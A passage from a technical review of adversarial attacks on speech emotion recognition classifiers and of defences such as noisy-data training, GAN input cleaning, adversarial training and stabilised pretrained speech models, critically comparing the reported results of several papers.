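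Background noise does more harm when an attacker selects it, even with a simple search. Jaiswal and Mower Provost tested an attack that tries different background sounds and looks for the quietest one that changes the classifier's prediction. Using only sounds that rarely alter the perceived emotion, it succeeded on 22% of recordings with five queries and 39% with 25. An attacker with full access to the model can do far more. In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026) found that noise with a thousandth of the speech's power cut accuracy on IEMOCAP from 67.5% to 0.8%.

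### Raising the share of noisy recordings

Latif and colleagues trained the classifier with noisy recordings making up 10% to 100% of the training data. Error under attack fell as that share rose. They show this only as curves, but *A systematic evaluation of adversarial attacks against speech emotion recognition models* (Facchinetti, Simonetta and Ntalampiras, 2024) puts the reduction at about 10 percentage points. Reducing the IEMOCAP classifier's error of 66.87% by that much would leave it worse than guessing.

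Read literally, a share of 100% means that the training data contained no clean recordings and so was no longer a mixture. Training at that share would, like the objective of Mądry and colleagues, have no term for the loss on clean examples, but it would also have no search for the worst case. The figure could instead mean one noisy copy for every clean recording, which would leave half the data clean. The fall in error is to be expected even without any special benefit from adversarial examples, because all the attacked test recordings were noisy and raising the share made the training data more like the test data.

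The paper does not report the error on clean recordings after this training, so it gives no evidence that the mixtures acted as a regulariser, and no way to choose the best share for a system that receives both clean and noisy speech. The training may well have increased the error on clean speech. Neumann and Vu trained on clean speech together with speech at several noise levels, and found that this improved accuracy on noisy speech but could lower it on clean speech.

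A later dissertation, *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development* (2023), tested the same idea with a more informative target, which was to make accuracy on speech with background noise match accuracy on clean speech. It raised the share of IEMOCAP training recordings with added noise in steps of 10%. A noise-robust version of wav2vec 2.0 reached the target at 30%, while a traditional network still fell short at 100%. The best share depends heavily on the model, and a pretrained one may need few noisy examples because it has already learned to handle noise.

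### Random noise and a network that cleans the input

Latif and colleagues compared training on their mixtures with two other defences. One added a little random noise to all the training data, a method that had worked against gradient attacks on images. The other left the classifier unchanged and cleaned its input with a generative adversarial network (GAN).

In this GAN, the generator receives the features of a noisy utterance, compresses them and reconstructs them without the noise. The discriminator is trained to distinguish the result from the features of a clean utterance. Latif and colleagues trained both networks on utterances with café, meeting and station noise, then passed the cleaned features to the emotion classifier. Their published objective rewards the generator for features that look clean but does not require it to preserve the emotion. They first trained the generator alone,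 which may have helped preserve the emotion.

The paper reports the two defences in separate tables, each with its own figures for the error before the defence:

| Data | Noise | Before random noise | With random noise | Before GAN | With GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAU-AIBO | Café | 56.87% | 54.02% | 68.82% | 38.31% |
| FAU-AIBO | Meeting | 52.58% | 49.24% | 62.58% | 36.02% |
| FAU-AIBO | Station | 53.57% | 48.51% | 66.87% | 35.14% |
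| IEMOCAP | Café | 64.58% | 56.73% | 65.87% | 49.20% |
| IEMOCAP | Meeting | 63.88% | 52.57% | 67.70% | 48.18% |
| IEMOCAP | Station | 66.87% | 60.87% | 69.87% | 46.24% |

The "before" figures should be the same for both defences, because they give the highest error of the undefended classifier under the same attack. But all six are higher in the GAN table, by 1.3 to 13.3 percentage points. Some pairs differ in only one digit, such as 52.58% and 62.58%, which suggests copying errors, but the paper does not explain the differences. The higher figures may overstate the GAN's benefit. For café noise on FAU-AIBO, the GAN reduces error by 30.5 points from the higher starting figure, but by 18.6 from the lower one.

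The GAN still gives a lower final error than random noise in every row. On FAU-AIBO, its error is also fairly close to the clean error of 31.65%. On IEMOCAP, the cleaned recordings give errors of 46% to 49%, so the classifier is still only slightly better than guessing. A deployed system would have to clean every recording because it couldn't identify the attacked ones, but the paper does not report how the GAN affects the error on clean speech.

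Training with random noise lowered the error by 3 to 5 points on FAU-AIBO and by 6 to 11 points on IEMOCAP. Latif and colleagues conclude that random noise helps only slightly, which is fair for FAU-AIBO. On IEMOCAP, however, it helped about as much as Facchinetti and colleagues say training on the attack's own noise does. The evidence that the mixtures were better than random noise is therefore weaker than Latif and colleagues suggest.

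### Noise that the defender has not heard

Both defences, training on mixtures and the GAN, were tested with the same three kinds of noise used in training. Latif and colleagues acknowledge that both require knowing the exact type of attack in advance. An attacker could switch from café noise to the noise of a busy road, but Latif and colleagues did not test such a change.

Tzeng, Busso and Lee (2025), in *Joint Learning using Mixture-of-Expert-Based Representation*, ran a test of this kind with a modern speech model (WavLM) and a different cleaning network. They trained on podcast speech mixed with babble, then tested on babble and on two noise collections not used in training, Freesound and DNS. The table gives the F1 score, averaged over four emotions, at an SNR of −5 dB, where the noise is about three times as powerful as the speech.

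| Training | Babble (known) | Freesound (new) | DNS (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 0.299 | 0.426 | 0.450 |
| Noisy speech | 0.386 | 0.472 | 0.474 |
| Speech cleaned by a separate network | 0.507 | 0.435 | 0.441 |

When the noise was familiar, as in the 2018 experiment, cleaning the speech worked much better than training on noisy speech. With new noise, training on noisy speech worked better. On DNS noise, cleaning gave a slightly lower score than doing nothing. Tzeng and colleagues explain that cleaning networks learn to make speech clear and may remove emotional cues along with the noise. The GAN's lead in 2018 may therefore have depended on the noise being familiar.

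Jaiswal and Mower Provost trained emotion recognition models on speech mixed with two categories of background sound and tested them on a third. They did better than models trained on clean speech, but still lost accuracy on the new noise. Echoes were especially difficult, perhaps because they add delayed speech to the recording and none of the other sounds contained speech.

### The 2020 follow-up

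Two years later, some of the same researchers stopped assuming that the defender knows the noise. In *Deep Architecture Enhancing Robustness to Noise, Adversarial Attacks, and Cross-corpus Setting*, Latif, Rana and colleagues (2020) trained only on clean recordings and altered copies, with no background noise or adversarial examples. They tested on IEMOCAP recordings with kitchen, park, station, traffic and cafeteria noise. They corrected several weaknesses of the 2018 study by using separate validation speakers to set the learning rate, repeating each experiment ten times and reporting SNRs. The task now had four emotions, so chance is 25%.

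They made two kinds of altered copy. Speed perturbation plays a recording 10% faster or slower. Mixup blends two spectrograms and their labels:

x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

With λ = 0.7, an angry and a neutral recording are mixed into one example labelled 70% angry and 30% neutral. This trains the network to change its output gradually between examples, which also encourages smoothness, but without searching for the worst direction. Speed perturbation may be riskier. Jaiswal and Mower Provost found that changing the speed of a whole utterance by 25% often altered the perceived emotion, and they recommend a limit of 5%.

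The new network combined an LSTM with a DenseNet, in which each convolutional layer receives the outputs of all earlier ones, and highway layers, whose gates let information pass through unchanged. Without augmentation, its accuracy on clean speech was 64.1%, compared with 62.1% for a simpler convolutional network with an LSTM (CNN-LSTM).

The group tested a similar but separately built baseline in *Multitask Learning from Augmented Auxiliary Data for Improving Speech Emotion Recognition* (Latif, Rana and colleagues, 2022). That network, a CNN-BLSTM, processed the recording in both directions and weighted its most informative parts more heavily. The noise tests were the same, but the augmentation also masked parts of the spectrogram. The table shows both papers' unweighted accuracy on noisy speech.

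| Network | Augmentation | 0 dB | 10 dB | 20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-LSTM, 2020 | None | 21.0% | 28.2% | 34.8% |
| CNN-LSTM, 2020 | Speed and mixup | 30.3% | 35.2% | 40.6% |
| Deeper network, 2020 | None | 24.4% | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| Deeper network, 2020 | Speed and mixup | 34.2% | 40.9% | 43.1% |
| CNN-BLSTM, 2022 | None | 33.5% | 39.2% | 41.7% |
| CNN-BLSTM, 2022 | Speed, mixup and masking | 34.8% | 41.2% | 43.8% |

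In the 2020 experiments, augmentation added 6 to 10 points to either network, while switching to the deeper network without augmentation added only 2 to 4. Augmentation also raised the deeper network's accuracy from 35.2% to 44.0% under a single-step gradient attack and from 32.8% to 37.4% under a multi-step one.

The 2022 results make both gains look less general. The CNN-BLSTM without augmentation came within two points of the best 2020 system at every noise level, and augmentation improved it by only one or two points. Much of the 2020 improvement may therefore have come from a weak baseline.

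The later paper also compares clean accuracy with and without augmentation, which the two earlier papers do not. On IEMOCAP, the CNN-BLSTM's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.1%, well within the standard deviation of almost two points between runs. On MSP-IMPROV, it rose from 57.2% to 58.5%. These altered copies therefore did not harm clean accuracy and may have improved it slightly, but the result does not show how training on background noise would affect it.

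Neither follow-up includes the 2018 mixtures or the GAN, so it remains unclear whether augmentation without noise works better than those defences. Such augmentation left the problem of noise largely unsolved. The best system in the 2022 paper also learned to recognise which alteration a recording had received and used 100 hours of unlabelled speech. Its accuracy still fell from 68.7% on clean IEMOCAP recordings to 46.5% at 20 dB, where the speech is 100 times as powerful as the noise.

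## Emotion from spectrograms: training and testing against gradient attacks

Latif and colleagues used background noise partly because they thought it too difficult to pass a gradient back through the computation of acoustic features. In *Generating and protecting against adversarial attacks for deep speech-based emotion recognition models*, Ren, Baird and colleagues (2020) avoided this difficulty by attacking the features directly. Their networks read log-Mel spectrograms as images, so a one-step attack could change every value, just as it could with handwritten digits. They trained on a mixture of clean and attacked spectrograms and reported both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Sahu had reported only clean accuracy, and Latif, after training on mixtures, had reported only accuracy under attack.

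Gradient attacks could also target the sound itself. Facchinetti and colleagues describe a 2017 attack by Gong and Poellabauer on two emotion classifiers that take the raw waveform as input. The attack raised their error rates from about 15% to 48% and 42.5%. Random guessing between the two classes would give an error rate of 50%.

### Seven emotions in Italian speech

The recordings came from DEMoS, a collection of Italian speech from 68 speakers in whom emotions were induced. Ren and colleagues used 9,365 recordings of anger, disgust, fear, guilt, happiness, sadness and surprise, and left out the 332 neutral ones. They put 24 speakers in the training set, 22 in a development set for choosing settings, and 22 in the test set, so the test speakers were new to the network. With seven emotions, random guessing gives an unweighted accuracy of 14.3%.

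Each spectrogram had 373 time frames and 64 frequency bands, or 23,872 values. Shorter recordings were looped to reach this length. Three convolutional networks classified the spectrograms: a plain one with four convolutional layers, and two deeper designs from image recognition, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. With ordinary training, the plain network and VGG-16 each reached an unweighted accuracy of 83.6% on the test speakers, and ResNet-50 reached 81.3%. Facchinetti and colleagues summarise the effect of the one-step attack as a drop in accuracy from about 80% to 20% as ε increased.

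### Higher clean accuracy from the mixture

Training used the same mixed objective as the handwritten digit experiments, with equal weight on clean and attacked examples. Attacked spectrograms entered training only after 1,000 of the 10,000 steps. By then the learning rate, which dropped by 10% every 100 steps, had fallen to about a third of its starting value. The adversarial examples therefore mostly refined a network that had already learned a good deal from clean speech.

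Ren and colleagues tried five values of ε, from 0.02 to 0.10, on each of three networks. In all 15 combinations, adversarial training gave higher clean accuracy on the test speakers than ordinary training, by 2.9 percentage points on average. Choosing ε by accuracy on the development speakers gives gains of 4.4 points for the four-layer network, 3.2 for ResNet-50 and 3.1 for VGG-16. This is better evidence of regularisation than Sahu's cross-validation results, for which the test sessions were also used to choose the settings. However, each network has only one reported baseline, so an unlucky baseline run would inflate all five of that network's gains.

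For the four-layer network, raising ε from 0.02 to 0.10 increased accuracy on clean spectrograms from 85.6% to 88.0% but reduced accuracy under attack from 80.0% to 57.0%. Anyone who chose ε by clean accuracy would therefore pick the setting that was much less accurate under attack.

But the ε in each result appears to apply to both training and testing, so the network trained with the largest changes was also tested against the largest. Its 57.0% therefore does not show that it was less robust than the other network. Comparing their robustness would require testing both at the same ε.

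### Pulling pairs of features together

A second version of the loss uses the fact that a clean spectrogram and its attacked copy express the same emotion. Write x′ for the attacked copy, and v and v′ for the feature vectors that the network's final fully connected layer computes from x and x′. The loss is:

0.4 J(x) + 0.4 J(x′) + 0.2 ‖v − v′‖₂

The last term penalises the distance between the two feature vectors. It resembles the VAT penalty, but it compares features instead of output probabilities, and its attack uses the true label.

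The table shows a selection of the results on the test speakers. Both networks had a clean accuracy of 83.6% with ordinary training.

| Network | ε | Mixture, clean | Mixture, under attack | Paired features, clean | Paired features, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer | 0.02 | 85.6% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 78.4% |
| Four-layer | 0.06 | 86.9% | 67.1% | 82.4% | 73.1% |
| Four-layer | 0.10 | 88.0% | 57.0% | 75.2% | 58.5% |
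| VGG-16 | 0.02 | 84.7% | 80.6% | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| VGG-16 | 0.06 | 87.8% | 77.0% | 83.9% | 81.5% |
| VGG-16 | 0.08 | 86.7% | 75.6% | 65.3% | 55.0% |
| VGG-16 | 0.10 | 87.0% | 71.6% | 83.3% | 76.9% |

Pairing the features improved accuracy under attack in 11 of the 15 combinations. It lowered clean accuracy in all 15 compared with the plain mixture, and in 13 the network was less accurate on clean speech than after ordinary training. VGG-16 gave the best compromise at moderate values of ε, where pairing gained four or five points under attack and still matched the ordinary network on clean speech.

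The VGG-16 result at an ε of 0.08 looks like a failed run. For the development speakers, Ren and colleagues trained a separate network with the same settings on half as much data, and it reached 79.2% on clean speech and 73.0% under attack. They do not report repeated runs, so it is unclear how often pairing fails this way.

Clean accuracy may fall because a network can bring v and v′ closer together by shrinking all its feature vectors, which lowers the penalty without making the network better at ignoring the attack. Mousavi and colleagues met this problem in 2026 when they penalised a similar distance in a pretrained speech model. They added a second term that kept the features of clean speech close to their original values. Without it, the features moved less under attack than in any other version, but clean accuracy was 18.7 points lower on average over four speech tasks, and accuracy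 under attack was 30.3 points lower.

### The random-noise control and the missing attacks

Ren and colleagues also trained with random noise, added either to the audio or to the spectrogram. Both versions reached 83.3% test accuracy, slightly below the 83.6% from ordinary training. The adversarial mixture that did best on the development set reached 86.7%. On this evidence, the whole gain came from the direction of the perturbation, unlike in the 2016 film-review experiments. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because they picked the adversarial result from many settings and do not give the size of the noise or say whether they tuned it.

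The figures for accuracy under attack need more caution because the networks were tested with the same one-step attack used in training. Networks trained this way can fail completely against a multi-step attack, as the experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs showed. No network was more accurate on attacked spectrograms than on clean ones, so there is no sign of label leaking, but gradient masking remains possible. Testing with a multi-step attack, or with adversarial examples from one of the other two networks, would have been an easy way to check for this, and Ren and colleagues list the second test as future work.

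### Federated training and random resizing

Chang, Laridi and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Federated Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Speech Emotion Recognition*, tested more attacks on the same recordings. Their main concern was privacy. In federated learning, each person's recordings stay on their device, which trains a copy of the network and sends only the new weights to a server. The server combines the weights from all the devices and sends the result back for another round.

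To add adversarial training, each device randomly splits its recordings in half at the start of a round. It attacks one half using its current copy of the network, then trains on the attacked and clean halves with equal weight. This keeps the number of training examples the same, unlike the 2020 experiment, which added an attacked copy of every clean spectrogram.

A second defence, applied when the network is in use, enlarges the spectrogram by a random amount, up to six frames and one frequency band, then pads it to a fixed size. This is meant to disrupt the exact pattern of an adversarial change while leaving the emotion recognisable.

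Chang and colleagues used the one-step attack, five-step projected gradient descent, and DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that moves an input just across the decision boundary. The table shows unweighted accuracy, and each row uses the same attack for training and testing.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Ordinary, with resizing | Adversarial, with resizing |
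|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 20.82% | 89.72% | 47.91% | 90.15% |
| Five-step | 9.96% | 87.31% | 41.55% | 89.20% |
| DeepFool | 2.96% | 1.98% | 71.34% | 72.32% |

Adversarial training worked well against the first two attacks but, on these figures, not at all against DeepFool. However, DeepFool has no fixed ε and keeps enlarging the change until the network makes a mistake or the attack runs out of steps, so it should bring almost any network's score close to zero. The size of the change needed is therefore the useful measure. Adversarial training may have made it much larger, but Chang and colleagues do not report it.

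The same feature of DeepFool probably explains why resizing worked so well against it. The attack stops just beyond the boundary, with a margin of 2%, so a slight disturbance is often enough to push the spectrogram back across. Chang and colleagues suggest instead that DeepFool overfits to one network. Either way, an attacker could easily set a wider margin.

The test of random resizing also favours the defender, because Chang and colleagues computed each adversarial spectrogram without accounting for the resizing they applied afterwards. There are only 14 possible sizes and at most 24 positions for each inside the padding. An attacker who knew about the defence could average the gradient over many of these combinations and look for a change that works on most of them.

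Clean accuracy rose from 94.08% to between 95.16% and 95.99% with adversarial training. This gain supports the finding of a regularising effect, and it did not come from extra examples. But Chang and colleagues put 80% of each person's recordings in the training set and the rest in the test set. The network had therefore trained on every voice in the test, which largely explains why its accuracy was so much higher than in 2020. For the same reason, the gain is weak evidence that adversarial training helps with new speakers.

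### Altered voices as a black-box attack

Gao, Yan and Dong (2022), in *Black-box adversarial attacks through speech distortion for speech emotion recognition*, borrowed three methods for disguising a speaker's voice. The first stretches or compresses the frequency axis, as if the speaker's vocal tract had a different length. The second, the McAdams transformation, shifts the resonances of the voice. The third smooths out rapid fluctuations in the strength of each frequency. None of them uses a gradient or needs to query the classifier, and each produces a playable recording.

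The McAdams transformation cut the accuracy of three published classifiers, tested on four emotions from IEMOCAP, from between 64% and 78% to about 10%. A speech recogniser still transcribed most of the words correctly, with its word error rate rising only from 11.2% to 17.5%.

These accuracies are hard to believe. They are well below the 25% expected from guessing, which is strange for a distortion not tailored to the classifier, as it was for Latif's background noise. Even the mildest stretching of the frequency axis reduced one classifier's accuracy from 74.8% to about 20%, although its published training method already includes random changes in vocal-tract length. An error in processing or scoring seems at least as likely as extreme sensitivity to the distortion.

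Gao and colleagues then added altered recordings to the training data with their original labels. The best of the three classifiers reached 64.6% after training on all three distortions, compared with 78.1% after ordinary training on unaltered speech. Gao and colleagues describe this as a fall of only 13.5 points, but do not make clear whether the 64.6% is for clean or altered speech. The defence recovered most of the lost accuracy if the figure is for altered speech, but substantially reduced accuracy if it is for clean speech. Training on one distortion at a time gave about 67% to 68%.

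It is also uncertain whether the original labels were still correct, because Gao and colleagues did not ask listeners to judge the emotion. The word error rate measures only how well the words can be recognised, and a voice can lose its emotion while every word remains clear. The labels are most doubtful for the smoothing method, since rapid changes in loudness can help make a voice sound angry or frightened.

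#### Cleaning the input first

In *Vaccinating SER to Neutralize Adversarial Attacks with Self-Supervised Augmentation Strategy*, Su and Lee (2022) put a separate network in front of the emotion classifier to remove adversarial changes. They designed it to work without advance knowledge of the type of attack, which Latif's GAN needed. Like random resizing, a purifying network needs testing against an attacker who knows about it, because a gradient can pass through the network to the input.

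### Newer attacks on undefended classifiers

Most later work has developed attacks rather than tested defences. In 2024, Facchinetti and colleagues compared seven attacks on emotion classifiers for German, Italian and English. Each classifier combined convolutional layers with an LSTM, took log-Mel spectrograms as input and assigned one of five emotions, so random guessing would give 20% accuracy.

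| Attack | What it does | German | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.9% | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Fast gradient sign | changes every value in one step | 10.9% | 7.0% | 14.6% |
| Basic iterative | repeats small gradient steps | 6.7% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| DeepFool | crosses the nearest boundary | 6.1% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | searches for a small change by optimisation | 6.9% | 8.5% | 6.0% |
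| Saliency map | changes the few most influential values | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| Pixel | changes a few values without a gradient | 54.7% | 36.4% | 32.2% |
| Boundary | uses only the predicted class | 4.5% | 7.6% | 20.4% |

The Boundary attack matters most for security because it needs only the classifier's predictions. On German speech it did more damage than four of the five attacks that used the classifier's parameters. Results differed little between German, Italian and English, and the three datasets differ in too many other ways to show much about the languages themselves.

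Some of these changes were very large. Facchinetti and colleagues rescaled the spectrograms to have a standard deviation of 1, then reported each attack at the setting that gave the lowest accuracy. For the one-step attack on German speech, ε was 1.25, so every value could move by more than a standard deviation. DeepFool moved values by 1.9 on average. The saliency attack is more worrying, because its average change was only 0.003 on German speech.

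Facchinetti and colleagues trained the classifiers on recordings with altered pitch and speed, which did not protect the classifiers from attack. They did not train any classifier on adversarial examples, so the seven attacks show how easily an ordinary emotion classifier fails, as Ren and colleagues had also found, but not whether the defence from 2020 would have worked. The clean accuracies may also be too high, because they appear to have made eight altered copies of each recording before dividing the data, which could put versions of one recording in both the training and test sets.

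#### Attacks that change only part of a recording

*STAA-Net* (Chang, Ren and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to attack waveforms. For each of the thousands of samples in a recording, the network outputs the magnitude of a change and a 0 or 1 that determines whether to apply the change. A penalty on the number of 1s keeps the attack sparse, leaving most samples unchanged. Once trained, the network attacks a new recording in about 0.01 seconds, without computing a gradient.

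STAA-Net was trained to fool one known emotion classifier and then tested on others. The table compares how often STAA-Net and a version of projected gradient descent changed the prediction on test recordings when the known classifier was built on wav2vec 2.0. Both attacks could change only some of the audio samples in each recording.

| Data | Attack | Samples changed | wav2vec 2.0 (known) | WavLM (unknown) |
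|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEMoS | Projected gradient descent | 23.1% | 99.1% | 33.6% |
| DEMoS | STAA-Net | 12.9% | 76.1% | 52.1% |
| IEMOCAP | Projected gradient descent | 15.9% | 91.8% | 35.7% |
| IEMOCAP | STAA-Net | 4.6% | 65.3% | 45.6% |

Projected gradient descent was stronger than STAA-Net in the white-box setting but weaker in the black-box setting. A good test of a defence would use both settings, since black-box attacks can expose gradient masking. Chang and colleagues tested four classifiers, none of them adversarially trained.

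*SIGMA* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses an explanation method to map the features that most influence the classifier's answer, and the attack may change only those. Other attacks and models can reuse the map without recomputing it. Sun and colleagues report competitive success rates on IEMOCAP and TESS, with a trade-off between fooling the classifier and keeping its explanation the same. The abstract mentions no adversarially trained target.

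SIGMA alters the features that a pretrained speech model has extracted from the recording. An outside attacker can't normally access these features, so the method is better suited to studying a classifier than to fooling one in use.

### From a changed spectrogram to a sound

To use one of the altered spectrograms from 2020, an attacker would similarly have to turn it into audio. The spectrogram does not record the exact timing of the waves, so the attacker has to choose that timing and find one waveform that fits all the overlapping frames. The spectrogram of the resulting sound will usually differ from the intended one, and the difference may remove the pattern that fooled the network. Ren and colleagues did not test this by converting their spectrograms back into sound.

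Looping short recordings adds another obstacle. The average DEMoS recording lasts 2.9 seconds and the longest 5.9, so the network's input typically contains the same speech about twice. The attack can change each repetition differently, while looping an altered recording would repeat the same changes exactly. For an average recording, the attack on the spectrogram can therefore independently change roughly twice as many values as a real attacker could.

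It is also hard to say how loud the changes would be, because Ren and colleagues do not state the spectrogram's scale. If the values are natural logarithms of power, an ε of 0.10 changes each band by 0.4 dB, which would be very hard to hear. If the researchers first rescaled a range of 80 dB to run from 0 to 1, the same ε means 8 dB, which would be obvious. On either scale the values are logarithmic, so a given change multiplies the power already in a band. In a nearly silent band it adds almost nothing, and the faint noise of any real microphone could cover it.

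As with perturbed word embeddings, these problems hardly matter for regularisation.

#### What listeners would hear

Few of these experiments included listeners. Facchinetti and colleagues listened to some of their attacked spectrograms as audio and say that people can usually detect the attack because the recording becomes noticeably quieter, but they do not report a formal listening test. The saliency attack leaves a few isolated values far louder than the rest, so rescaling the sound to fit them may make everything else quiet.

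Attacks on the waveform have no conversion problem, but they can still be audible. Chang and colleagues judged STAA-Net by comparing the highest peak of the recording with the highest peak of the added noise. On DEMoS the ratio was about 17 dB, which they regard as imperceptible, although the rule they cite requires a value close to 20 dB or more. At 17 dB, the noise peaks at about a seventh of the speech's peak. Listeners could well hear that as crackling, especially in a pause. The ratio also doesn't measure how many samples the attack changes, so a sparse attack scores no better than a dense one with the same peak.

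Mousavi and colleagues used a stricter limit, with noise at a thousandth of the speech's power, but acknowledge that people may still hear it. One of their attacks therefore shapes the noise according to what human hearing can detect. Against their main defence on IEMOCAP, this attack was considerably weaker than their strongest unshaped one but still did substantial damage. It left accuracy at 45.8%, compared with 32.1% for the unshaped attack.

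### Adversarially trained speech models

The same experiments by Mousavi and colleagues are the strongest test so far of adversarial training for emotion recognition. They attacked the waveform with four methods, each using 50 steps and two restarts, and computed gradients through the whole system. Two of the attacks specifically targeted the defence. A recording counted as correct only if the classifier labelled it correctly under each of the four attacks. Adding more steps and restarts did not further lower their main model's accuracy.

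They started from three large pretrained speech models, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. In the usual arrangement, the pretrained model stays fixed, and a new task learns only a weighted average of its layers and a linear classifier on top. Write z(x) for that average and m(x) for the distance from z(x) to the nearest decision boundary. An attack δ cannot change the answer if:

‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖ < m(x)

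A defender can therefore make the representation move less or make the margin wider. Mousavi and colleagues did both. They first trained the speech model on 100 hours of unlabelled speech, using a 10-step attack to find the largest movement in any layer and a penalty to reduce it. Like VAT, this needs no labels. The penalty has to cover every layer because a later task may rely on any of them. They then fitted the classifier to clean emotional speech and adjusted it to widen the margins, using no adversarial examples in either step.

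The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under attack for four emotions from IEMOCAP, averaged over three runs of the final classifier. The last row shows conventional adversarial training of the whole model on emotional speech, which was tried only on wav2vec 2.0.

| Training | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT | WavLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.5% / 0.8% | 68.9% / 0.9% | 71.2% / 1.3% |
| Stabilise the last layer only | 64.8% / 9.8% | 66.3% / 11.4% | 68.5% / 12.9% |
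| Stabilise all layers | 65.2% / 26.5% | 66.8% / 29.1% | 68.9% / 31.5% |
| Stabilise all layers and widen margins | 64.0% / 29.6% | 65.5% / 32.7% | 67.7% / 34.0% |
| Adversarial training on emotion | 62.6% / 38.7% | – | – |

The defences keep accuracy under attack from falling close to zero. But a classifier that always answered "neutral" would be right about 31% of the time on the usual IEMOCAP utterances, and no attack could lower that. The 29.6% result is below this baseline, and full adversarial training is only about eight points better. The same full training worked much better on other tasks, such as spoken keyword recognition, where accuracy was 91.0% without an attack and 82.9% under attack. Emotion classes overlap more, so many recordings probably lie close enough to a decision boundary for a small perturbation to move them across it.

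Every defence also lowered clean accuracy, and full adversarial training lowered it by about five points. Ren and colleagues had found a rise of about three points. The experiments differ in almost every respect, but two differences fit earlier results. The first is pretraining. Kurakin and colleagues had argued that adversarial training lowers clean error mainly when a network overfits. Ren and colleagues' 2020 networks learned from a few thousand recordings without pretraining, while wav2vec 2.0 had already learned a general representation that adversarial training could damage. The second difference is multi-step training, which also lowered clean accuracy on images.

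Full adversarial training took 10.7 hours per task on one graphics processor. Stabilising all the layers took 18.9 hours but is done only once for each speech model, and widening the margins added 0.37 hours per task. Together, these two steps take less time than full adversarial training when a model is used for two or more tasks, but they protect emotion recognition less well.

Attackers may also be able to download the pretrained model that a recogniser is built on, a problem researchers have examined more closely in speech recognition. *TransferBreaker* (2026) considers an attacker who has the public base model but not the privately fine-tuned version. Standard adversarial training, which builds examples against the model being trained, still left a high word error rate under such attacks. *TransferBreaker* proposes building them against the public model instead, since the attacker will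 use that one. The same idea could apply to emotion recognisers built on wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM.

There seems to be no comparable published test of adversarial training for emotion recognition in audio language models, which take a recording and answer questions about it in words.
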